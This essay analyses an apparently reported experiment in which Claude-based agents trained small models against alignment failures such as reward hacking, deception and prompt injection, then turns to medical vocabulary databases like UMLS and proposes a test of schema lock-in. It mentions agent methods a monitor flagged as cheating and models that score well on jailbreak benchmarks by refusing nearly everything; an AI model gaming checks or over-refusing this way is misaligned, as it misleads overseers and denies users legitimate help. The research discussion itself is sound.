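In August 2026, four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen and colleagues gave automated alignment researchers something close to a structured research database. Before the experiments began, AI agents wrote a survey of earlier work in a fixed format. Other agents then read the survey, added to it, and described each new idea on a form with set sections. Chen and colleagues never changed the format, so evidence about its effect has to come from what the agents proposed and from the parts of the system that did vary.

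The experiment covered ten alignment failures, one at a time. For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The team continued until its scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

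Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks. If a method closes 50%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 0.22. If it closes none of the gap on the third benchmark, its overall score is 0, however well it does on the other two.

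### One entry per method

Four "librarian" agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the survey. One covered general safety training, another methods for the failure in question, a third the failure's causes and the pitfalls in measuring it, and the fourth recent related work. Each agent wrote one entry per method, with a name and category, a summary, the key insight and when it would help, the objective or loss (the quantity training tries to reduce), and a recipe detailed enough to repeat the work.

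Chen and colleagues reproduce an entry that an agent added while working on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The entry describes a way of training a model on its own outputs so that it forgets less of what it knew. Its category is "mechanism" and its relevance is "high". It gives a detailed recipe, including the learning rate, and its applicability field lists the method as a way to protect a small model's general abilities that takes few resources. An agent with half an hour of training time could use such an entry immediately.

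Before training a model, each agent also wrote a mini-paper with a title, abstract, motivation, related work, method, data, experimental setup and compliance declarations. It had to cite at least five works and give the loss as an equation. The system froze the mini-paper before there were any results, so the agent could not change its reasoning to fit the outcome. A monitoring agent compared each paper with the code and rejected any paper that left out details a reader would need to repeat the run.

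The records of failed methods are unusually good in some respects, because they include the reasoning, full recipe and code for every method that reached training, whether or not it worked. But the mini-paper has no section on why a method failed, because agents wrote it before they knew the result. Wen and colleagues imagined a fault in the training logs that couldn't be seen from a score alone, and a fault like that would have to be recorded somewhere else.

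### An objection with no field

Suppose an agent working on deception decides that the failure is badly defined. The definition covers a model that, under pressure, states something it knows to be false. But a model can also mislead people with true statements. If a buyer asks whether a used car passed its last inspection, the model can truthfully say yes and leave out that the brakes have failed since. The agent concludes that a model could stop lying, in the sense defined, and still deceive its users.

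A survey entry can include parts of this argument, such as a summary and sources, but it is supposed to describe a method, and the argument has no loss function or training recipe. The mini-paper is stricter, because the monitoring agent rejects any paper that lacks an objective or a description of the training data. The scoring program accepts only a trained model. An agent might have been able to post a note about the definition on the forum where agents shared findings, but the note could not have changed the benchmarks or the score.

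The agent could fill in every field by recasting its objection as a method that trains the model to volunteer relevant facts. However, all three benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used to score deception come from MASK, which defines lying as contradicting one's own belief. The new method might not improve those scores, in which case the leaderboard would show a zero. Later agents would see a failed method for reducing deception, with no sign that its author had meant to question the measure.

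Chen and colleagues themselves noted that lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not work for the other. They applied this distinction when they chose the benchmarks, before the agents started work. One librarian looked for known pitfalls in the usual metrics, but it too had to record its findings as entries about methods.

The human participants worked under similar limits. As a comparison group, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method through a web form, with fields for the objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. An automated check confirmed that each submission addressed the correct failure from the list. The comparison between people and agents therefore excludes any proposal to redefine the failure.

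### How a failure qualified

Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a deployed model could plausibly show. Each failure needed public benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A model scoring above 0.9 had too little room to improve, and one scoring below 0.05 might lack the ability to do the task. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately scored samples and had to finish in about 30 minutes. The researchers checked roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.

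These rules make sense for telling real improvements from noise, but they exclude rare failures. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand and the score is the share of safe replies, its baseline is 0.999, so the failure does not qualify. A failure that develops over days of work would probably exceed the time limit. The two pricing agents from the invented registry would need a benchmark that tests several models together, but each team here repaired one model.

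Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss future work: "Without benchmarks, AARs have nothing to hill-climb against." (AARs are automated alignment researchers, and hill-climbing means improving a score step by step.) They explain that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures and building software that turns a few examples of a failure into a test. Either could add a failure to the list, if that failure appears in a single model's behaviour.

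The amount of testing required also affected the list. In later runs on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the benchmarks with Petri, a tool in which one AI holds test conversations with another and a judge rates the results. One audit could rate ten "safety dimensions" from the same conversations, whereas separate benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations of every trained model. Chen and colleagues also call these dimensions ten alignment failures, but only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty are recognisably on both lists. The new list omits power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection, and its additions include child safety and emotional reliance. Anyone comparing the two sets of results as "the ten failures" would therefore be comparing mostly different things.

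### What the agents proposed

The agents wrote up 1,601 methods in all, and a monitor flagged 39 of them as cheating. The table gives the most common training method for each failure and the best score the team reached. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Self-distillation trains it on its own outputs, produced under conditions that make it behave better.

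| Failure | Methods | Most common training method | Share | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | Preference optimization | 100% | 96% |
| Sycophancy | 216 | Self-distillation | 98% | 26% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | Supervised fine-tuning | 96% | 57% |
| Power seeking | 125 | Preference optimization | 95% | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 149 | Supervised fine-tuning | 94% | 79% |
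| Deception | 162 | Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 200 | Supervised fine-tuning | 88% | 40% |
| Social bias | 169 | Preference optimization | 61% | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | Supervised fine-tuning | 59% | 67% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues call each failure a "method monoculture", which fits the first seven rows but is too strong for the last three. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization around the middle of the run, once it had started to score better. The agents could therefore abandon an early favourite within two days.

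Sorting the same methods into different categories gives a different result. To measure idea diversity, Claude Opus 4.8 used the literature to build a separate list of seven to ten method families for each failure. Chen and colleagues then calculated Shannon entropy over a moving window of 41 methods and divided it by its maximum possible value, so that a score of 1 means the ideas are spread evenly across the families. The average score stayed near 0.5 and declined slightly. Most teams narrowed to one family partway through, but the teams working on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

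Reward hacking is therefore at the top of the table for uniformity and also among the three most varied failures. Every method used preference optimization, so entropy by training method is 0. By family, the same 44 methods are varied, presumably because they differ in what data they use or which behaviour they reward. Both results are correct, but someone allocating money from the first would look for new approaches to reward hacking, and someone using the second might see no need to. (The second result is also less secure for reward hacking than for the others, because a window of 41 methods covers so much of a 44-method run that it could hide a late collapse.)

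The methods look similar across failures when they are sorted a third way. About 74% of all methods trained the small model partly on its own outputs. The rules probably explain much of this, since the monitoring agent rejected any method that took its training data from a stronger model.

### Why the agents converged

Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. On sycophancy, nearly all the methods followed a single 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others. The differences between failures support this explanation. The leading method was supervised fine-tuning for six failures, preference optimization for three and self-distillation for one. All ten teams used the same survey format, model and time limits, so the format alone cannot explain those differences. It could still have strengthened whatever the literature favoured, because a well-tested method comes with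 a recipe and fills fields that a half-formed idea would leave blank.

The model's own habits are harder to separate from the influence of the literature, because Claude had probably learned from many of the same papers in training. One comparison suggests that the agents were somewhat more conventional than people. A panel of three Claude models scored how surprising each idea was given earlier work. The human ideas averaged 42 out of 100, and a typical sample of the agents' methods averaged 33. The scale places the agents' average among "obvious" combinations of standard techniques and the human average just inside the next band up. But the best human idea and the best agent method for deception shared the same core, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure. If people also arrive at this idea, the agents' habits cannot be the only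 cause.

The scoring rule probably mattered a great deal, at least for sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues allowed only plain supervised fine-tuning in separate runs, the best scores were 4.5% and 6.0%, compared with 26.4% without the restriction. When they also allowed self-distillation, the best score rose to 18.7%, and 84% of the methods that passed the capability checks used it. Plain fine-tuning scored low partly because the benchmarks were combined with a geometric mean, which one weak result can pull down sharply. It closed about 40% of the gap on one benchmark but only about 1% on another. Agents trying to raise this score had a good reason to settle on self-distillation, whatever the survey looked like. A different way of combining the benchmarks might have made fine-tuning look much more promising.

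Only two of the 1,601 methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training limit of 30 minutes on one GPU, though the limit does not explain why the agents chose one of the faster methods over another. A database built from these runs would contain almost nothing about reinforcement learning, and a reader who did not know about the limit might conclude that the approach was unpromising.

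Removing the survey could have shown whether it narrowed the agents' ideas. The researchers ran this test on sycophancy, along with two others, and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

| Internet access | Survey | Shared forum | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

Among teams without internet access, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum, where agents shared results and code, lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access did not detectably lower the score, which was higher without it. However, each condition was a single run, and Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than these gaps, so they call the ordering suggestive. The team with neither survey nor internet also finished less than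 three points below the full system, so the survey's apparent value depends on which runs are compared.

Even with more runs, these figures could not test the lock-in claim, because they measure how well the agents scored, not how varied their proposals were. The report on these runs gives no breakdown of the methods. If the team without a survey also settled on self-distillation, the survey cannot have caused the convergence. The forum is another plausible cause, since it let agents extend one another's code, and a successful early method could have spread through the team.

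In a further test, the agents proposed less obvious methods when the rules required it. For sycophancy and power seeking, a judge approved a method for training only if it scored above 60 for surprise. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The best score on sycophancy was 34% instead of 23%, which might mean that the usual approach had crowded out a better one. But a difference this large could also be luck, given how much the survey tests varied on the same task. On power seeking, the best score was 41% with or without the rule. In Petri's conversations, the unusual method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

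Some direct evidence suggests that the literature and the scoring rule each contributed to the convergence, and together they could account for most of it. The schema may have added to it, but no condition varied the fields of the survey or the mini-paper, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how much.

### Starting from human ideas

If the survey's format steered the agents, a different starting point might have led them elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested starting points much more thoroughly than they tested the survey. They ran 30 teams that each began from a specific human idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups reached similar scores. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

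On jailbreaks, they also compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each. In one, all five agents started from the same human idea. In another, each agent started from a different one. The third had no human ideas and had the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error. Early proposals were more varied when the agents started from five ideas (an entropy of 1.9 bits) than when they shared one (1.5 bits), but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy if ten of every eleven methods belonged to the same family.

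These results are good evidence against one version of the worry, in which the first categories an agent sees determine everything it does later. They also suggest that a database with a wider range of ideas would not be enough to keep research varied, because agents with a single score to improve soon gave up the extra variety. The weak-to-strong team that began with vague directions did better than the team without them, so the outcome may depend on the task or how specific the directions are.

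### Held-out tests and the choice of measures

Two other results suggest that convergence did little harm here. Idea diversity stayed roughly flat while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues conclude that broader exploration was not associated with better performance. Scores also reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. But most searches improve fastest at the start, when there is most to gain, so this pattern doesn't show whether more variety would have helped later.

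The results on new tests are stronger. For each of the ten failures, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on it every time. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri's conversations, these methods scored safer on average than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements therefore extended beyond the tests the agents were working on.

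Those tests still use the experiment's definition of each failure. Chen and colleagues required the hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones in a different setting, and they wrote the instructions for Petri's conversations to target that mechanism too. This was the right way to find out whether a fix generalises, but it means that a model trained to stop lying under pressure could pass every test for deception and still mislead the buyer of the used car with a true answer.

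The researchers did vary one part of the structure, the choice of benchmarks, and it had a large effect. A team that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. Its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model 11.9% worse on a third. In a larger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each had a different benchmark to improve. On average, their winning methods had almost no effect on the tests they had not seen, so the teams had solved different problems under the same label.

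The results of that trial also depended heavily on what else the researchers measured. A model can avoid helping with harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43.1%. Without the check, the record would have shown the agents as much more successful.

Recording only that a method passed a check can lose information, even when the check is sensible. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, the chosen methods lowered the score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because the test had so few questions that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. A database field that stored only "capability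 preserved: yes" would mislead later researchers by omitting these drops.

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to automate, because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgement. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, on the danger of automating work that people cannot reliably check. The argument holds for comparing two methods' scores, but people still had to decide that these benchmarks were good measures of deception or power seeking. Chen and colleagues did this partly by reading about 25 examples from each benchmark.

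Bowkis and colleagues consider choosing a measure one of the hardest tasks to supervise. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. People often get such judgements wrong. Physicists once believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments helped to correct that belief. In alignment, a mistaken judgement could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

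The researchers expect people to set the targets in the early stages of automation while agents optimise against them, as in this experiment. At a later stage, agents would propose new measures and research programmes. The 1,601 mini-papers would prepare them poorly for this, because every one takes its failure and benchmarks as given. An agent that learned what alignment research looks like from these records would find many examples of improving a score and none of arguing that the score is wrong.

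Anthropic has released the experiment's code, so other researchers could write two surveys of the same papers, one with entries about methods and the other with entries about claims concerning the failure, and compare what the agents propose. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimate for an agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Seven runs with each survey would cost about $13,400, plus the cost of the GPUs. The scoring program would still accept only trained models, so an agent challenging a definition would also need somewhere to submit its argument.

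## Databases that keep several classifications of the same records

A database can store both an entry about a method and an entry about a claim for the same paper. The AI Incident Database similarly lets different groups label the same incidents. A much larger example in medicine is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine has published for over 30 years. Its main part, the Metathesaurus, joins vocabularies that doctors, insurers, librarians and regulators developed for their own purposes, including the ICD, MedDRA and the Gene Ontology.

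### One concept in many vocabularies

The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009) uses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to show how the links work. Every occurrence of a name in a source vocabulary gets its own identifier, so "Atrial Fibrillation" has one identifier in MeSH, the library's subject headings for medical papers, and another in a psychology vocabulary. Software groups identical spellings, then minor variants such as plurals. Finally, editors judge that "auricular fibrillation" means the same thing and link all these names to one concept. A name can also belong to several concepts. "Cold" is a temperature in one vocabulary, an infection in another and an acronym for a lung disease in a third.

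The source vocabularies keep their own structure after the editors link them. For example, ICD-10 puts Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, under "other disorders of adrenal gland", while other vocabularies have a named heading for underactive adrenal glands. The Metathesaurus includes all of these hierarchies. If two vocabularies conflict on how two concepts are related, it includes both versions and labels each with its source. Users can then remove any vocabulary they don't want.

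The library still imposes its own view in a few places. Its editors decide which names are synonyms, a task the manual describes as "not an exact science", although the database also records which names are synonyms in each source. The editors also assign every concept to at least one of about 130 broad types, such as "Disease or Syndrome", from a single list. Software picks each concept's default name using a ranking of the sources.

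The latest release of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years* reports about 4.4 million concepts from 218 vocabularies in 2021. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, attribute the drop to the library merging some sources in 2022 and retiring the associated concepts in 2023.

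### Errors in the links

Editors sometimes fail to link names that mean the same thing. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* found two concepts for the level of aluminium in blood, one with the British spelling and one with the American. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* describes a more serious case, which affects programs that look for undiscovered links between a disease and a treatment by finding things that papers connect to both. UMLS has separate concepts for Raynaud disease and Raynaud phenomenon, and some of the evidence for a link with fish oil is under Raynaud phenomenon. The distinction may be useful to a doctor, but a program that starts from Raynaud disease will miss that evidence.

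Editors can also create too many links. In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) tested three large vocabularies: FMA for anatomy, the National Cancer Institute's (NCI) thesaurus, and SNOMED CT for clinical records. Each was consistent by itself. When they joined FMA and NCI using the 2009 links, 5,015 entries became contradictory, meaning nothing could fit them. Joining FMA and SNOMED CT produced 16,764 such entries, and joining SNOMED CT and NCI produced 76,025.

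Some links were wrong. FMA distinguishes a joint from a set of joints, but the Metathesaurus linked both to "joint structure" in SNOMED CT, which implied that they were the same. Other contradictions came from real disagreement between vocabularies, as in the following case, where the links are correct. In FMA, the lung is a material object and the chest cavity is an immaterial space, so nothing can be both, but NCI's entries imply that the membrane around the lung is located in something that is both.

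Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues then used a program to delete conflicting links, which left the three pairs with only 2, 44 and 0 contradictory entries. This suggests that wrong links caused most of the contradictions. But the program deleted 13,358 of the 19,622 links between SNOMED CT and NCI, and the researchers called it "rather aggressive", so it probably removed some correct links that exposed real disagreements.

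An alignment database can avoid part of this problem by attaching two classifications to the same paper without declaring any of their categories equivalent. Nobody then has to decide whether "collusion" in one scheme means the same as "multi-agent failure" in another. But a search for either term will miss papers labelled only with the other, as with Raynaud disease.

### Claims that carry their authors

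Unlike UMLS, which records the vocabulary a statement came from, a nanopublication records who made it. *Rosetta Statements* (2024) describes a nanopublication as the smallest unit of publishable information. Its three parts give the claim, how someone arrived at it, and the publication details. Each nanopublication has a permanent identifier, so other people can cite it. *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum* (2026) compared nanopublications with Wikidata, the protein database UniProt and other large collections. Only nanopublications recorded authorship, time, type of evidence, how well established the claim was, and the roles of the people or programs involved. The evidence types are similar to the Gene Ontology's evidence codes.

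This format suits rival classifications because putting a paper in a category can be a claim. Someone who thinks a paper is in the wrong category can publish a second classification under their own name without replacing the first.

The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG) is an online service where researchers describe the contents of papers as structured data. Users can define their own templates for each kind of statement, so a researcher with an unusual claim doesn't have to wait for the maintainers to add a field. *Rosetta Statements* explains that ORKG users can publish these statements as nanopublications, with a separate one for each version, so later readers can see what a classification was before someone changed it.

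Disputes are harder to record in a form that programs can use. Micropublications, which extend the same idea, also link each claim to evidence, support and challenges. Wikidata has its own way of marking statements as disputed or outdated, but according to *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), it only partly defines what these marks mean. A program may be unable to tell a claim that someone contests from one that an editor has merely passed on.

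Software can at least require records to link to the original wording, which the critics of Study 329 needed to recode its harms. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) describes a format that requires a page number and a short phrase from the source paper for every claim. Validation software rejects any record without them. Curators who can't get the exact words can enter a paraphrase, but they must mark it as one. In a pilot with six papers, all 95 claims had a source phrase. The rule guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show that the phrases supported the claims.

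### One alignment result, stored this way

The record below continues the invented case of the two pricing agents. Its names, dates and wording are invented too.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Original text | "Each agent passed every test alone, but together they settled on a high price. The grant ended before we could repeat this with five shops." (p. 7) |
| Classification 1 | Scheme: failures and methods. Failure: collusion. Method: multi-agent test. By A. Lind, 4 May 2026 |
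| Classification 2 | Scheme: unit of assessment. Unit: a market, including the shop owners. By M. Duarte, 11 June 2026 |
| Reason for stopping | Unfunded. By A. Lind, 4 May 2026 |
| Dispute over category | Duarte rejects "collusion" because neither agent had a plan to cooperate. Lind replies that the effect on buyers is the same. Unresolved |

A search for either "collusion" or "market" now finds the record. The dispute field also contains the researcher's objection to the list of failures, which the original registry had no place for. An automated researcher that reads the whole record will learn that two people disagree about what kind of problem this is.

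The reason field has four main values. "Refuted" means a proof or a fair test counts against the idea, and "unfunded" means money or staff ran out. "Superseded" means another approach does the same job better, and "untested" means nobody has tried the idea properly. The Shallow Review's Graveyard puts all four under "inactive". None of them fits Google DeepMind's decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, so the field also needs an "other" value. The original text matters most for records marked "other".

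### Objections and replies

Several schemes can share an assumption. According to the National Library of Medicine's manual, a concept missing from every source vocabulary will generally be missing from the Metathesaurus too. Both schemes in the invented record rest on the assumption that the problem is harm caused by AI systems, so neither would suit a paper about people mistreating AI systems. User-defined templates partly solve this, because anyone who notices the gap can add a third scheme. But an automated researcher that has read only the first two schemes may be unlikely to notice it.

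Keeping several classifications also increases upkeep. For the May 2026 release of UMLS, the library updated 81 source vocabularies. Linking every vocabulary to shared concepts keeps the work manageable, since 195 vocabularies would otherwise form 18,915 pairs to compare. Even so, Nguyen, Yip and Bodenreider (2021), two of whom worked at the library, called the process "costly, time-consuming, and error-prone" in *Biomedical Vocabulary Alignment at Scale in the UMLS Metathesaurus*. *Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings* reports that the number of terms added each year has grown since 2010, while the share mapped to other terms has slowly fallen.

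Machine learning can take over some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to suggest synonyms, and it found 91% to 92% of the true pairs, about 23 percentage points more than rules that imitate the library's current process. They used the editors' past decisions as the correct answers, so the model learned the editors' view of which terms are synonyms. In an alignment database, this could make one group's judgements harder to change.

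The evidence is strongest for the objection that users settle on one view, however many the database offers. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used UMLS to help language models answer medical questions. Almost all used only two of the Metathesaurus's 23 tables, those for names and relations, and ignored the full hierarchies. The most common choice was to keep names from only one vocabulary, which discards what UMLS adds to any single source. Three systems kept only two vocabularies, which left about one linked concept per exam question instead of about 68.

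Convenience probably explains much of this. The National Library of Medicine's manual tells users to customise the Metathesaurus for their purpose, but the library now also offers ready-made versions. One includes only the vocabularies without extra licence terms, so a user in a hurry may end up with a selection based on copyright. An alignment database could return all of a record's classifications together by default. Readers would then see that there is more than one, though they could still use only the first.

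A capable agent might not need any of these schemes if it can read the text. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when they retrained two older question-answering systems on four releases of UMLS, two subsets, and an empty version that kept only two meaningless placeholders. One system answered between 37.5% and 38.7% of exam questions correctly with real UMLS data, and 37.4% with the empty version. The other scored between 37.7% and 39.3% with real data and 36.7% with the empty version, so the data may have helped it slightly. The choice of release or subset made little difference to either system.

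Other results favour structure. Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, gave a small model, Llama 3 8B, access to a graph built from UMLS. Its accuracy rose by over 3 points on one set of medical questions and 5 on another. But they compared this only with giving the model no outside information, so the same facts in plain text might have helped just as much.

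An agent looking for a neglected approach has to decide what to look for, unlike one answering exam questions with settled answers. Anthropic's agents did best with local files they could browse, but tens of thousands of papers would be too many to browse. A database that keeps the original text alongside its classifications lets agents use either, and only an experiment can show which produces broader proposals.

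### A direct test

To test whether a database's categories lock in a framing, experimenters could classify a few hundred papers and abandoned projects under two schemas. Schema A would sort them by failure and method, and schema B by the unit each study assesses and the claim it makes. The experimenters would then export three versions of the records, one with A's categories, one with B's, and one as plain text. Every fact in one version's fields would have to appear somewhere in the other two, so that only the arrangement differed.

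Each run would give an agent one randomly chosen version and ask for ten research proposals. Every run would use the same model, instructions, search tool and time limit. Agents would write in free prose and, unlike those in Anthropic's study of ten failures, could submit an argument that the field has defined its problem badly. A fourth group would get no records, as in Zeng and colleagues' empty version, to show what the model proposes by default.

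An editor would then remove any wording that revealed which version an agent had used. Judges who didn't know the version would sort the proposals under a third scheme, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. It might sort them by what would change if the project succeeded: a model, a test, an organisation's rules or researchers' concepts. This scheme wouldn't be neutral either. The difference between two groups could be calculated as:

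D = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of proposals in category i under each schema. If A's proposals were split 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and B's were split 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, D would be ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30, so 30% of A's proposals would have to change category to match B's split. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the experimenters would repeatedly shuffle whole runs between the two groups and recalculate D.

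The judges would also count the proposals in which an agent questioned the problem definition, for example by arguing that a failure was badly defined or that researchers were assessing the wrong unit. Suppose this happened in 10% of proposals under A and 20% under B. With 20 runs per schema, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors if the proposals were independent. But proposals from the same run tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.2 between them would reduce the gap to 1.7 standard errors, too little to be convincing. Doubling the number of runs would raise it to 2.4. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs $4 an hour. At that rate, 160 five-hour runs across the four groups would cost about $3,200, plus the judges' time.

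To test whether a difference lasts, the experimenters would save each run's proposals as new records under the same schema and give the enlarged database to another agent. After five rounds, they would switch half of the databases from schema A to schema B and reclassify everything in them. If the agents' proposals still resembled A's several rounds later, the old schema would have kept its influence through the records it helped to produce. If they soon resembled B's, the old schema would have been easy to leave, which would be evidence against lock-in.

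The clearest evidence against the lock-in claim would be a test large enough to detect a ten-point gap that found no difference between A and B in either the spread of proposals or the rate of questioning. If A and B differed from plain text but not from each other, the cause would be having a structure at all, and the choice of categories would matter little. If all three versions produced the same narrow proposals, the likely cause would be the papers or the model, and the group without records would help show which.

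The experimenters should also repeat the test with and without giving the agents access to the full papers. If the schemas made a difference only when agents lacked that access, maintainers could do more good by providing the full text than by designing better categories.
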